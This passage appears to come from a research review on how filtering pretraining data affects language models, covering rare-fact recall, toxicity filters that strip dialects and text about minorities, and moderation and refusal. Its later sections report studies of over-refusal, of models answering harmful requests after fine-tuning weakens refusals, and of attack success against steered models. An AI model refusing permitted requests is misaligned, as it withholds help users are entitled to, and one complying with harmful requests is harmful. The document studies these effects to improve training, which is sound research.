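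### Larger models and search tools

These losses might be less serious in larger models, which need fewer documents to learn a fact. OLMo 2's scores on names mentioned once rose from 54% to 68% as the model grew. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) also suggests, based on only three models, that larger models need to see two names together less often before they represent the relation between the names in a simple form. In the formula Smith and colleagues fitted, doubling the parameters makes up for a tenfold drop in *S*.

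Early forecasts for rare facts now look too pessimistic. Kandpal and colleagues estimated in 2022 that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 supporting documents. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether models given the start of a Wikipedia passage could supply the fact that came next. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro supplied 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts. Gemini 3 Pro supplied 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages. However, it could answer ordinary questions about only 63% of these stored facts until it was allowed to reason first.

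However, Wikipedia facts are relatively prominent, and even very large models do much worse on obscure subjects. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 for references on climate change but 0.43 for references on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with only 32 scholarly works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the school dropout topic.

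A model can't recall an arbitrary name or date that it never read, however large it is. Extra reasoning doesn't help much either. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of those they hadn't stored. Some of that 5% to 20% may have been lucky guesses or inferences from related facts.

Search tools are a better remedy. When Kandpal and colleagues added three paragraphs from a Wikipedia search to the prompt, accuracy improved most on rare facts. A filtered model with search can correctly give the date of a little-known massacre that its training data never mentioned, as long as a reliable page gives the date.

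A model can look up a missing fact only if it recognises that it needs to search. Ye and colleagues asked models to judge whether their own answers were right. The 32-billion-parameter model judged correctly 80% to 84% of the time on material from its training data, but only 53% to 55% of the time on later events, barely better than chance. A model with gaps left by a filter may judge its answers about the missing facts just as poorly, and may give a wrong name or date instead of searching. Search also works only if the source is online, and it is of little use to people who run open models offline or live where the government also censors the web.

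## Dialects, registers and text about minorities

Filtering pretraining data can weaken a model's grasp of certain ways of writing as well as its knowledge of facts. Developers use toxicity filters to keep out abuse and pornography, but these filters often give high scores to harmless text that mentions minorities or is written in certain dialects or registers (the styles of particular settings, such as song lyrics or old newspapers).

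Pretraining filters could remove more text about minorities, or text in certain dialects and registers, than other text. Models trained without this text could become worse at predicting it and give worse help to the people who write it. There is good evidence of uneven removal and some evidence of worse prediction, but the evidence that users get worse help because of pretraining filters is mostly indirect.

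Most of the research is about African American English, a variety of English that many African Americans speak and that has its own consistent grammar. For example, its speakers can say "he running" where standard English needs "he is running". Linguists call this rule-governed construction the zero copula.

### Why harmless text scores as toxic

A blocklist matches words regardless of who uses them or why. Some Black and gay speakers have reclaimed slurs and use them among themselves as friendly or neutral words, but a blocklist flags these uses along with insults.

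Classifiers take more of the text into account, but they learn from comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. Labellers who don't know African American English often mistake it for rudeness, as Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) explain in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. Many abusive comments are also aimed at minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are unusually common in the toxic examples. A classifier can then learn to treat the dialect or these words as signs of abuse.

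Perspective, one of the most widely used classifiers, estimates the probability that a text is toxic. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) ran it on tweets in African American English and in White-aligned English. It scored 27.9% of the African American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the White-aligned English tweets. The tweets also differed in content, so some of this gap may not be error.

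The researchers found a similar pattern with identity terms. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the passages that an ordinary language model wrote, but in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. One researcher read 50 passages and judged 32% false positives, 34% toxic and the rest unclear.

### What the C4 blocklist removed

C4 is a large public corpus of web pages, widely used for pretraining. Its creators deleted every page containing a word from a blocklist originally written to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine. The list includes slurs, but also "sex". Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without this step.

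When 100,000 of the deleted documents were grouped by vocabulary, only 31% were in groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. Among identity terms, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to be in deleted documents. In a sample of 50 documents mentioning "lesbian" or "gay", most were the offensive or sexual text the list was meant to catch, but 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither, and several discussed subjects such as same-sex marriage.

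The differences between dialects were larger. The blocklist removed 42% of documents that a classifier labelled as African American English and 32% of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled as White-aligned English. After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of C4.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) later counted the documents again in *Data Caricatures*. They found that the blocklist cut the number in African American English by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604, while the whole corpus shrank by about 8%. Even without the blocklist, the dialect's share would have been only 0.11%. The blocklist made an existing shortage worse, but most of the shortage came from other causes, such as which web pages the corpus drew on.

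These figures also depend on a dialect classifier trained on tweets, which is often wrong about web pages. Deas and colleagues had three speakers of African American English, all with a background in linguistics, check a sample. Their judgments imply that only about two in five of the documents the classifier was at least 50% sure of contained any features of the dialect, after weighting by the number of documents at each confidence level. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The true removal rate for African American English could therefore be higher or lower than 42%, depending on how often the blocklist removed the mislabelled pages.

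Deas and colleagues used another program to look for 17 grammatical features, and every one became less common after filtering, which supports the view that the blocklist affects the dialect itself. The zero copula, the most frequent feature before filtering, fell well down the ranking afterwards. Because speakers from different regions and classes use these features to different degrees, the filter may affect some groups of speakers more than others.

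### Training on filtered text

Dodge and colleagues expected such filtering to make models perform poorly on text from and about minorities, but they didn't train any models to test this. Welbl and colleagues tested it by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4 and others on versions of C4 without the documents that Perspective scored above a threshold.

| Threshold | Documents kept | Loss on the least toxic text | Loss on the most toxic text |
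|---|---|---|---|
| No further filter | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

These thresholds are much stricter than the 0.7 to 0.9 that content moderators normally use with Perspective. A threshold of 0.05 removes documents that the classifier scores as almost certainly harmless.

Welbl and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia to measure the effect of filtering on text about different groups. The ordinary model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, loss rose for both, but more for sentences about female actors. Among ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering, at 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans, but the largest increase afterward. Initial differences in difficulty can't explain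 these results, because each increase is measured from the ordinary model's loss on the same text.

Loss also rose more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in White-aligned English. The ordinary model was already much worse at predicting tweets in African American English, with a loss of 5.53 compared with 4.77. This means it typically gives the correct next token a little under half the probability it does in White-aligned English.

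This is the most direct evidence that filtering pretraining data weakens a model on a dialect, but it probably understates the effect. The ordinary model was also trained on C4, from which the blocklist had already removed much of the African American English, so the experiment measures only the additional effect of filtering with Perspective.

The strictest filter also left much less text to learn from, which could hurt rare varieties more than common ones even if the filter were unbiased. Welbl and colleagues saw no sign of overfitting, but a model trained on a random 22% of C4 would have been a better check. All their models are small by current standards, and a larger model trained on more text might learn the dialect well from the documents that remain. Dolma, a newer corpus, has about 3.1 million documents that the dialect classifier labels as African American English. That is 11 times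 as many as C4 has, though only 0.12% of Dolma's documents.

### A small rise in loss can hide a large bias

Welbl and colleagues also warn that similar losses don't prove that a model treats groups equally. Their argument starts with a filter on a model's output. Suppose the filter accepts any flagged document with a small probability ε and otherwise makes the model try again. The filtered system will still produce any given document with at least ε times its original probability. For a document of *n* tokens, this means

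increase in loss per token ≤ −ln ε ÷ *n*

If the filter accepts only 1% of documents about female actors, the system will write about them roughly 100 times less often, provided such documents were rare to begin with. But the total loss on a 500-token document about them rises by at most 4.6 nats, which is again diluted across the tokens to about 0.009 nats each.

Like this system, a model that learned perfectly from a corpus filtered the same way would rarely mention female actors unprompted, yet could predict text about them almost as well as before. Real models learn imperfectly and will usually lose some skill too, so their loss may rise more. A large difference in loss between groups is therefore good evidence of bias, but a small one doesn't rule it out. To find this kind of bias, evaluators would need to look at what the model writes when it can choose the subject.

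### Detoxifying a finished model

Xu and colleagues report more dramatic results, but these are only indirect evidence about pretraining filters, because all four of their methods start from an already trained model, GPT-2. One method trains it further on harmless comments. The other three change how it generates text without changing its parameters. Two of these steer its word choice away from toxicity, and the third generates ten continuations and keeps the least toxic.

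The tests paired harmless tweets in African American English with White-aligned English versions of the same tweets, which is a fairer comparison than using unrelated tweets. Before steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English versions. Strengthening one steering method raised that ratio to almost 400. Another steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities.

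Crowdworkers then compared the detoxified models' continuations of 100 tweets with GPT-2's. The detoxified models did worse when the tweet was in African American English, particularly at staying on topic. With one method, the workers preferred the detoxified continuation for its relevance half as often for tweets in African American English as for tweets in White-aligned English.

Of the four methods, further training on harmless comments is the closest to filtering pretraining data, because the model learns from text selected by a toxicity label. But it moves a finished model towards a narrow set of online comments, whereas a pretraining filter removes part of a much broader corpus, so the effects of one shouldn't be assumed to be the same size as the effects of the other. The experiments do support the proposed mechanism, since four quite different methods that relied on the same kind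 of biased labels all produced models that handled the dialect less well.

### Which newer filters affect which text

Many developers have replaced blocklists with classifiers, and Deas and colleagues tested whether this helps. They ran 16 automated filters on 235,490 web documents in African American English and as many in White-aligned English. Thirteen of the filters, including the toxicity classifier used for Dolma, gave lower average scores to African American English and so are more likely to remove it.

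That was the only toxicity classifier in the test. Another filter identifies English, and the other 14 score quality, often by comparing a document with sources such as Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users recommended. The result is therefore more informative about quality filtering than safety filtering. It is also based on average scores, so it doesn't show how many documents a developer would lose at a given threshold.

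Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of conversations in the dialect than tweets or hip hop lyrics, and 12 were more likely to keep tweets than lyrics. But few conversation transcripts are online, and lyrics are easier to find. At least 12% of the African American English documents in C4 share a run of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics, and a model that learns the dialect largely from lyrics may learn a distorted version of how people speak.

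*What Are They Filtering Out?* is more informative about filters meant to reduce harm. It tested seven filters on web pages that mention identifiable people, dividing the people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", a category that includes African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
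|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hate-speech word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to recommended web pages | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

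The blocklists and toxicity classifiers generally removed more mentions of women, while the quality filters removed more mentions of men. *What Are They Filtering Out?* also found that, among Western women, the harm filters most often removed mentions of pornographic actors, an occupation that wasn't among the most common before filtering. Part of the gender gap therefore comes from sexual content that developers intended to remove. Removing this content may help explain why loss rose more on text about female actors in Welbl and colleagues' experiments.

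The three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of mentions in every group, and Perspective removed about 0.1%. A developer who uses them at these settings is unlikely to remove much text about women or minorities. The blocklist figures are less reassuring because they are based on individual sentences, whereas C4's creators deleted the whole page if it contained a single listed word.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) reports much larger disparities in an audit of 72,659 web sentences that at least one of four pretraining filters had flagged. Within this set, the C4 blocklist flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. For women and men, the figures were 61.4% and 47.3%. These percentages are shares of the already flagged sentences, not of all web sentences mentioning each group.

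These rates don't show how much web text about each group a filter would remove, because every sentence in the set had already been flagged. Suppose the blocklist flags ten sentences about each of two equally common groups, and another filter flags ten different sentences about the second group only. Within the flagged set, the blocklist's rate is 100% for the first group and 50% for the second, even though it flagged equally many sentences about each and the second group lost more text overall.

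In the audit's most extreme result, the blocklist flagged 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, while two toxicity classifiers flagged 8.1% and 0.4% of the same sentences. The audit analysed regions with as few as 50 sentences, so a few repetitive pages could have produced this result.

Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences from the audit and would have kept 88.5% of the ones the pretraining filters had flagged. The researchers chose many of the sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them, so the error rate on ordinary web text may be lower. Still, the students' answers show that the filters flag plenty of text that a reader would find harmless or useful, such as a sentence about how doctors examine warts.

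### Historical texts and other languages

Toxicity classifiers trained on modern comments work poorly on old books and newspapers. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) examines a public-domain corpus of mostly eighteenth- and nineteenth-century texts. An existing classifier tended to give high toxicity scores to texts with many capital letters and to ordinary words such as "fear" and "army". Scanning errors make classification harder still. In one newspaper collection, a word on common blocklists always referred to a female animal.

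Arnett and colleagues trained their own classifier to score texts from 0 to 3 on each of five kinds of harm, including racial bias and violence. Texts with a low total stay as they are, those in the middle range get a warning that explains the problem, and a language model rewrites those that total 7 or more. They set lenient thresholds because they considered removing too much almost as bad as removing too little.

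This keeps most of the old language in the corpus, but rewriting can still falsify the historical record. When a passage contained only a toxic belief, the language model sometimes replaced it with an argument against that belief. A model trained on the rewritten text could learn that a nineteenth-century writer held views the writer opposed. The paper tests how well the classifier works, but not how the whole process affects a model's understanding of historical language.

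There is less evidence about dialects of languages other than English. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open multilingual model, describes a toxicity filter for nine languages, including Chinese, Polish and Portuguese. The filter uses a separate classifier for each language and removes the 5% of that language's documents with the highest toxicity scores. This prevents it from removing a much larger share of one language than another, but it doesn't protect dialects within a language.

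For example, suppose a dialect accounts for 0.1% of the documents in a language, and the classifier wrongly puts half of them among the most toxic 5%, which the filter removes. The dialect loses half its text, but those documents make up only 1% of what the filter removes. A random sample of 100 removed documents would include one of them on average.

### Whether users get worse help

A model can be worse at predicting text in a dialect and still understand a question asked in it. None of the studies of pretraining filters gave a matched pair of models the same requests in two dialects and compared how useful their answers were.

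Welbl and colleagues come closest, and they measured an improvement. They gave tweets in both dialects to the ordinary model and to the one trained with the strictest filter, then asked people to rate the toxicity of the continuations. The average score fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for African American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for White-aligned English, so the filter protected speakers of African American English from toxic continuations at least as much. But these ratings don't measure whether the continuations were relevant or helpful.

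*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models reproduced stereotypes about African Americans' upbringing, though in a more positive tone than human writers used. The paper names training data as the likely cause, but the problem could be prejudiced text that the filters left in as well as everyday speech that they removed.

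*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes a test suited to comparing filtered and unfiltered models. The test splits matching texts in African American and standard English into a beginning and a continuation, then measures the model's perplexity for all four combinations. A model that handles both dialects equally well should have lower perplexity when the continuation is in the same dialect as the beginning. If a filtered model had lower perplexity on the standard English continuation after either beginning, and the unfiltered model didn't, that would be good evidence that the filter had caused a bias.

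Even that would not quite mean worse help. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in standard English. For these users, the model's ability to understand the dialect probably matters more than its ability to write it.

Parts of a commercial system added after pretraining can also cause poor service. Developers often use guardrails, separate models that block unsafe requests or replies. The three guardrails that Stranisci and colleagues tested flagged women and transgender people more often than men and cisgender people in the same set of sentences. When a user's harmless request fails, the cause may therefore be a guardrail rather than a gap in pretraining.

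### Better filters and later training

The easiest remedy is to filter less strictly. A Perspective threshold of 0.5 would remove only 0.6% of C4 documents, compared with the 78% that Welbl and colleagues removed at 0.05. Perspective's developers also focused their bias reduction on higher scores, so a very low threshold may lose much of that benefit. However, a model filtered less strictly trains on more toxic text. In 25 attempts at continuing a harmless prompt, the ordinary model produced at least one toxic continuation 44% of the time, compared with 28% for filtering at 0.2 and 17% at 0.05. The mildest filter, at 0.2, achieved more than half of the reduction while removing only 15% of the documents.

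Better classifiers could improve the trade-off itself. Welbl and colleagues don't regard the harm to minorities as unavoidable, and they mention that labels could be improved by telling labellers a writer's likely dialect before they judge a comment. Xu and colleagues also recommend better labelling, but they note that it can cost more and that methods for training a fair classifier on biased labels were still far from perfect.

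A developer could also set a separate threshold for each dialect, so that the filter removes the same share of harmless text from each. This would work only if the developer could identify the dialects reliably, which the classifier that most of these studies used often can't do on web pages. Asking speakers of a dialect to read a sample of the removed text would be slower but more trustworthy. Stranisci and colleagues suggest publishing how often a filter flags text about each group, which would at least let others see the problem. Dolma's creators are among the few who have checked their toxicity classifier on several English dialects.

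Later training might repair the damage done by a pretraining filter. The missing text usually still exists, so a developer could add conversation transcripts or other everyday writing during midtraining or post-training. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* instead tries activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it generates text and takes less compute than more training. But none of these studies takes a model weakened by a pretraining filter and measures how far later training restores its understanding of a dialect.

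Adding more text also poses risks to the people who wrote it. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting African American English without its speakers' involvement could expose private information or spread caricatures of the dialect. Their reviewers judged that about half of the C4 documents with features of the dialect were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some were social media posts in which companies imitated the dialect to sell products.

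## Content moderation, red-teaming and refusal

A toxicity filter could weaken a model at tasks that require understanding abuse, even if the filter never removed a harmless sentence. Online platforms use language models to find hateful or fraudulent posts. Developers use them for red-teaming, which means trying to make an AI system misbehave before release so they can fix its faults. An assistant also has to recognise which requests to refuse.

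### How exposure could help

A lot of abuse uses ordinary words and numbers, which makes it harder to recognise than open insults. Neo-Nazis write 88 for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. A model that has read neither their forums nor articles about them may mistake an 88 in a username for a birth year. A fraudulent message about an unpaid delivery fee differs only slightly from a real one, and a reader learns the differences by seeing many of both.

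Red-teaming also requires the model to write requests like those real abusers send. If a filtered model can write only stilted requests, the system being tested may pass, and its developer may release it with faults that better tests would have found.

Developers usually teach refusal with examples, and the model has to infer what the refused requests have in common. A model that is poor at recognizing harmful intent may rely on individual words instead. It might refuse a gardener who asks how to poison slugs, yet help a landlord who politely asks for a letter to frighten a tenant into leaving.

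Filters usually leave in some news reports, court records and research that describe abuse, and a model might learn enough from those to moderate content. Developers can also train a moderation model on labelled examples after pretraining. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether filtering makes models any worse at moderation.

### Detection after toxicity filtering

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues provided the first controlled evidence in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). They pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4 without its usual blocklist step and on the Pile, which combines 22 sources such as books, web pages, research papers and code. For other models, they filtered the corpora by removing every document whose Perspective toxicity score exceeded a threshold, which they varied from 0.95 down to 0.3. Another version used C4's original blocklist, and another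 used an inverse filter that removed the *least* toxic documents from C4.

They then trained each model further on labelled examples and tested how well it recognised toxic text in three collections. Social Bias Frames covers offensive posts and the prejudices they imply. DynaHate contains hate speech written over several rounds to fool classifiers, of which the researchers used the third and fourth. ToxiGen contains machine-generated statements about minorities, many of them subtly hateful. The detection score is the percentage chance that a model rates a random toxic text as more toxic than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50.

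The table gives the results for C4. The last column shows how often at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt was toxic.

| Filter | Text kept | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate, round 3 | DynaHate, round 4 | Toxic continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 92.2% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 49.6% |
| None | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | 41.8% |
| 0.95 | 97.7% | 90.7 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 83.4 | 41.9% |
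| 0.9 | 94.9% | 90.4 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 83.9 | 40.3% |
| 0.7 | 85.8% | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 | 34.8% |
| 0.5 | 75.8% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 | 30.0% |
| 0.3 | 60.8% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 | 19.8% |
| Blocklist | 78.6% | 89.8 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 31.8% |

Stricter filters made the models less likely to write toxic text, but also worse at recognising it. The strictest filter more than halved toxic continuations, but lowered the model's score on the fourth round of DynaHate from 84.2 to 75.6. If each model's ratings of hateful and harmless posts follow bell curves of equal width, and a platform accepts wrongly flagging 5% of harmless posts, the unfiltered model would catch about 41% of hateful posts and the filtered one about 25%.

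That is the largest drop in the study. ToxiGen scores fell by less than a point at every threshold. On the Pile, the strictest filter lowered the score on DynaHate's fourth round only from 84.1 to 81.3. By the same calculation, that drop means catching 35% of hateful posts instead of 41%.

Longpre and colleagues trained one model for each setting, and what appears to be the same unfiltered C4 model scores 91.2 on Social Bias Frames in one table and 93.1 in another. A gap of a point or two on one test may therefore be noise. The overall trend is more convincing, because detection averaged over the four tests got worse with each stricter threshold in both corpora.

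Each filtered model also had 10,000 steps of training on labelled toxic and harmless text before the test, which gave it a good chance to catch up, but the gap remained. A platform that gives a model its rules and asks for a judgement, without this extra training, would rely more on what the model learned in pretraining. The loss might be larger in that case, but the study didn't test it.

The inverse filter gave the best toxicity detection on all four tests, but also the most toxic continuations. Longpre and colleagues recommend it to developers who mainly want to detect toxic text. More generally, they suggest that pretraining should preserve a model's ability to recognise toxicity, and that developers should use later methods to stop the model from producing it.

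### Less text or different text

Toxicity filtering also lowered scores on questions unrelated to toxicity. Longpre and colleagues trained the C4 models on a set of ordinary questions and tested them on other question sets, which they grouped by source or type. The figures below are percentage changes from the unfiltered model.

| Question set | Threshold 0.95 (98% of text kept) | Threshold 0.9 (95% kept) | Threshold 0.7 (86% kept) | Threshold 0.5 (76% kept) | Threshold 0.3 (61% kept) |
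|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | −1.0 | −2.2 | −2.1 | −4.2 | −3.8 |
| Web | −0.4 | −1.1 | −1.4 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| Books | +0.2 | −0.6 | +0.1 | −0.9 | −1.4 |
| Biomedical | −0.5 | −3.0 | −2.9 | −3.3 | −2.5 |
| Academic | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| Common sense | +1.7 | +2.9 | −0.9 | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| Contrast sets | +1.3 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −3.5 |
| Average | +0.2 | −0.7 | −1.2 | −2.0 | −2.7 |

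Contrast sets are existing questions that people have altered slightly to make them harder. With 76% of the text kept, the average fell by 2.0. The researchers acknowledge that this may be due only to having less data. The models seem to have trained for the same number of steps, so those trained on filtered text had less variety and more repetition. There was no model trained on a random 76% of C4 to show how much that matters.

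Other models in the study partly fill this gap. A quality filter that left 46% of C4 raised the question-answering average by 0.7% and detection by 1.8%. Removing all code and mathematics from the Pile (19% of the text) changed both by 0.2% or less, while removing books (7% of the text) lowered question answering by 2.7% and detection by 1.3%. The kind of text removed therefore seems to matter more than the amount.

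Toxicity filters may hurt question answering because they remove long, well-edited writing, including novels, over a few scenes or some swearing. The toxic passages themselves may not help a model answer ordinary questions. The Pile's books contain much more profanity and sexual content than its other sources, but they also score highly for quality. In C4, documents with high toxicity scores are about 2.5 times as long as others. If the loss in question answering comes from removing this kind of writing, a filter that removed only the offending passages might avoid most of it while still weakening toxicity detection.

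### Adding toxic text to a clean corpus

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the amount of text from C4 fixed and added varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme and abusive content. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the corpus. They trained two models of about a billion parameters on each mixture. A shortage of clean text therefore can't explain any difference between the mixtures, although the models with more 4chan data also had more text in total.

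As the share of 4chan data rose, the models got better at judging whether ToxiGen statements were toxic. They saw four worked examples and had no further training, so this test is closer to prompted moderation than the earlier experiment was. General ability hardly changed. The average score on eight standard benchmarks stayed between 0.51 and 0.52, and with the number of training tokens held equal, MMLU rose from 31.2% with no 4chan data to 32.8% with 20%.

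The researchers propose a reason why this exposure might also make toxicity easier to correct. Models often represent a concept as a direction in the space of their internal signals. When there are more concepts than dimensions, some directions have to overlap, so suppressing one concept also disturbs others. For a concept *i* with direction *vᵢ*, a vector of length 1, they define its entanglement as

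*Eᵢ* = max |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*|, taken over all other concepts *j*

A concept's entanglement is 0 if its direction is at right angles to every other concept's direction and 1 if it lies along the same line as another's. Researchers measured entanglement in a tiny model with four dimensions and 12 artificial concepts, where even the best possible arrangement leaves some pair of directions with an overlap of at least √(8 ÷ 44), or about 0.43. Concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and became less so as the researchers added examples of them.

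The evidence from the larger models is consistent with this but modest. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from each attention head's internal signals. Attention heads are the many small components that pass information between tokens. When 4chan made up 25% of the training data, average accuracy was about 1 percentage point higher than with C4 alone. More heads also reached unusually high accuracy, which matters for correction because their main method adjusts only the 30 best heads.

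Activation steering shifts a model's internal signals away from toxicity. The experiments also tried supervised fine-tuning on good answers and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table compares pretraining on C4 alone with pretraining on a mixture containing 10% 4chan data. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on prompts from ToxiGen and from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished sentences. Loss is measured on ordinary web text.

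| Correction | ToxiGen: C4 only | ToxiGen: with 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts: with 4chan | Loss: C4 only | Loss: with 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
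| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan is more toxic than the C4 model before correction but less toxic after any of the corrections. However, steering of the same nominal strength raises its loss more, so it is fairer to compare the two models at similar loss. With medium steering, the 4chan model has a loss of 2.85, close to the C4 model's 2.88 with strong steering. The 4chan model is then much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33). The DPO result is more persuasive, because the 4chan model's toxicity fell much further on both datasets at nearly the same loss. Supervised fine-tuning also lowered the 4chan model's toxicity considerably, but only to slightly below that of the fine-tuned C4 model.

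When 4chan text made up more than 10% of the pretraining data, steered models became more toxic again, though still less toxic than the steered C4 model. In a separate test with 200 harmful requests, attacks succeeded on 38.5% of requests against the strongly steered 4chan model and 46% against the strongly steered C4 model, a difference that could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues show that a base model's toxicity can be a poor guide to how toxic it will be after post-training. Their claim to give a definitive answer on whether to filter toxic text is too strong, because they used small models, one forum and one definition of toxicity. Few developers choose between a clean corpus and one that is 10% 4chan, and the results don't show whether the scattered abuse in ordinary web text has the same benefit.

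### Rewriting, refusals and warning tags

Maini and colleagues tried to expose models to harmful subjects without the harmful text. Their classifiers rated web pages from 0 (safe) to 5. They rewrote pages rated 1 to 3 and based refusal dialogues and moral lessons on those rated 4 or 5. They then compared 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on different combinations of the data.

The main measure was how often a model went along with harmful requests. Every model first had post-training that included examples of refusal, then further training on grade-school mathematics. Harmless training like this tends to weaken refusals, so the test measures how well refusals hold up after it. The benchmark average covers nine tests.

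| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered | Benchmark average | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% | 35.2% | 7.0% | 27.4% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% | 34.6% | 5.7% | 27.1% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | 43.5% | 33.0% | 7.7% | 28.7% |
| Refusal dialogues also added | 25.1% | – | – | – | – |
| Moral lessons also added | 20.0% | 42.9% | 33.3% | 4.7% | 28.8% |
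| Warning tags and safer search also added | 8.4% | – | – | – | – |

Pretraining on only the safest pages made the model more likely to answer harmful requests. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model which has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. They used the higher of two ratings for each page, so the filter was strict and also removed many harmless pages. The gap is only 5 points, and they report no repeated pretraining runs that would show how much of it is chance.

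Rewriting then reduced the share of harmful requests the model answered from 43.8% to 33.6%, which is better evidence that careful exposure helps. But this step also added text in an unusually cautious tone, so exposure wasn't the only thing that changed. The later gains are weaker evidence about exposure, because refusal dialogues give the model direct practice at refusing.

Scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, fell by about 2 points in both versions with rewritten text, although the benchmark average showed no apparent loss of capability. The drop may be noise, but it is consistent with the concern that rewriting removes names and dates. GSM8K and MMLU can't establish whether the models lost capability, because the models solved few of the mathematics problems and scored within 4 points of guessing on MMLU. The benchmark comparison also leaves out the version with warning tags,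 which had the best safety result.

To check for excessive refusal, the researchers used 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects and found that the treated model was at least as helpful as the ordinary one. But they mention a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal in their introduction, so the effect on helpfulness is uncertain.

Tagging is the treatment most relevant to moderation because it trains a model throughout pretraining to recognise unsafe text by predicting a warning token near it. Models answered about 30% of harmful requests when the tags were added only in post-training, compared with about 8% when they were used in pretraining. A platform might be able to use the probability of the tag as a moderation score, but Maini and colleagues didn't test their models as moderators.

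### Refusing questions about an unfamiliar subject

These results suggest that a model must know about something to refuse it reliably. Rathi and Radford found a clear exception in the models they had pretrained on data filtered to remove medical content. They gave their 1.8-billion-parameter models ordinary chat training, then taught them to refuse consumer health questions and answer general requests. They repeated the refusal training three times for each model and tested the resulting models on new questions of both kinds.

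The model trained with medical tokens removed refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse general requests notably more often. Loss masking, which keeps medical words as context, led to slightly fewer refusals than no filtering. The document-filtered model did worst, refusing general requests almost as often as health questions.

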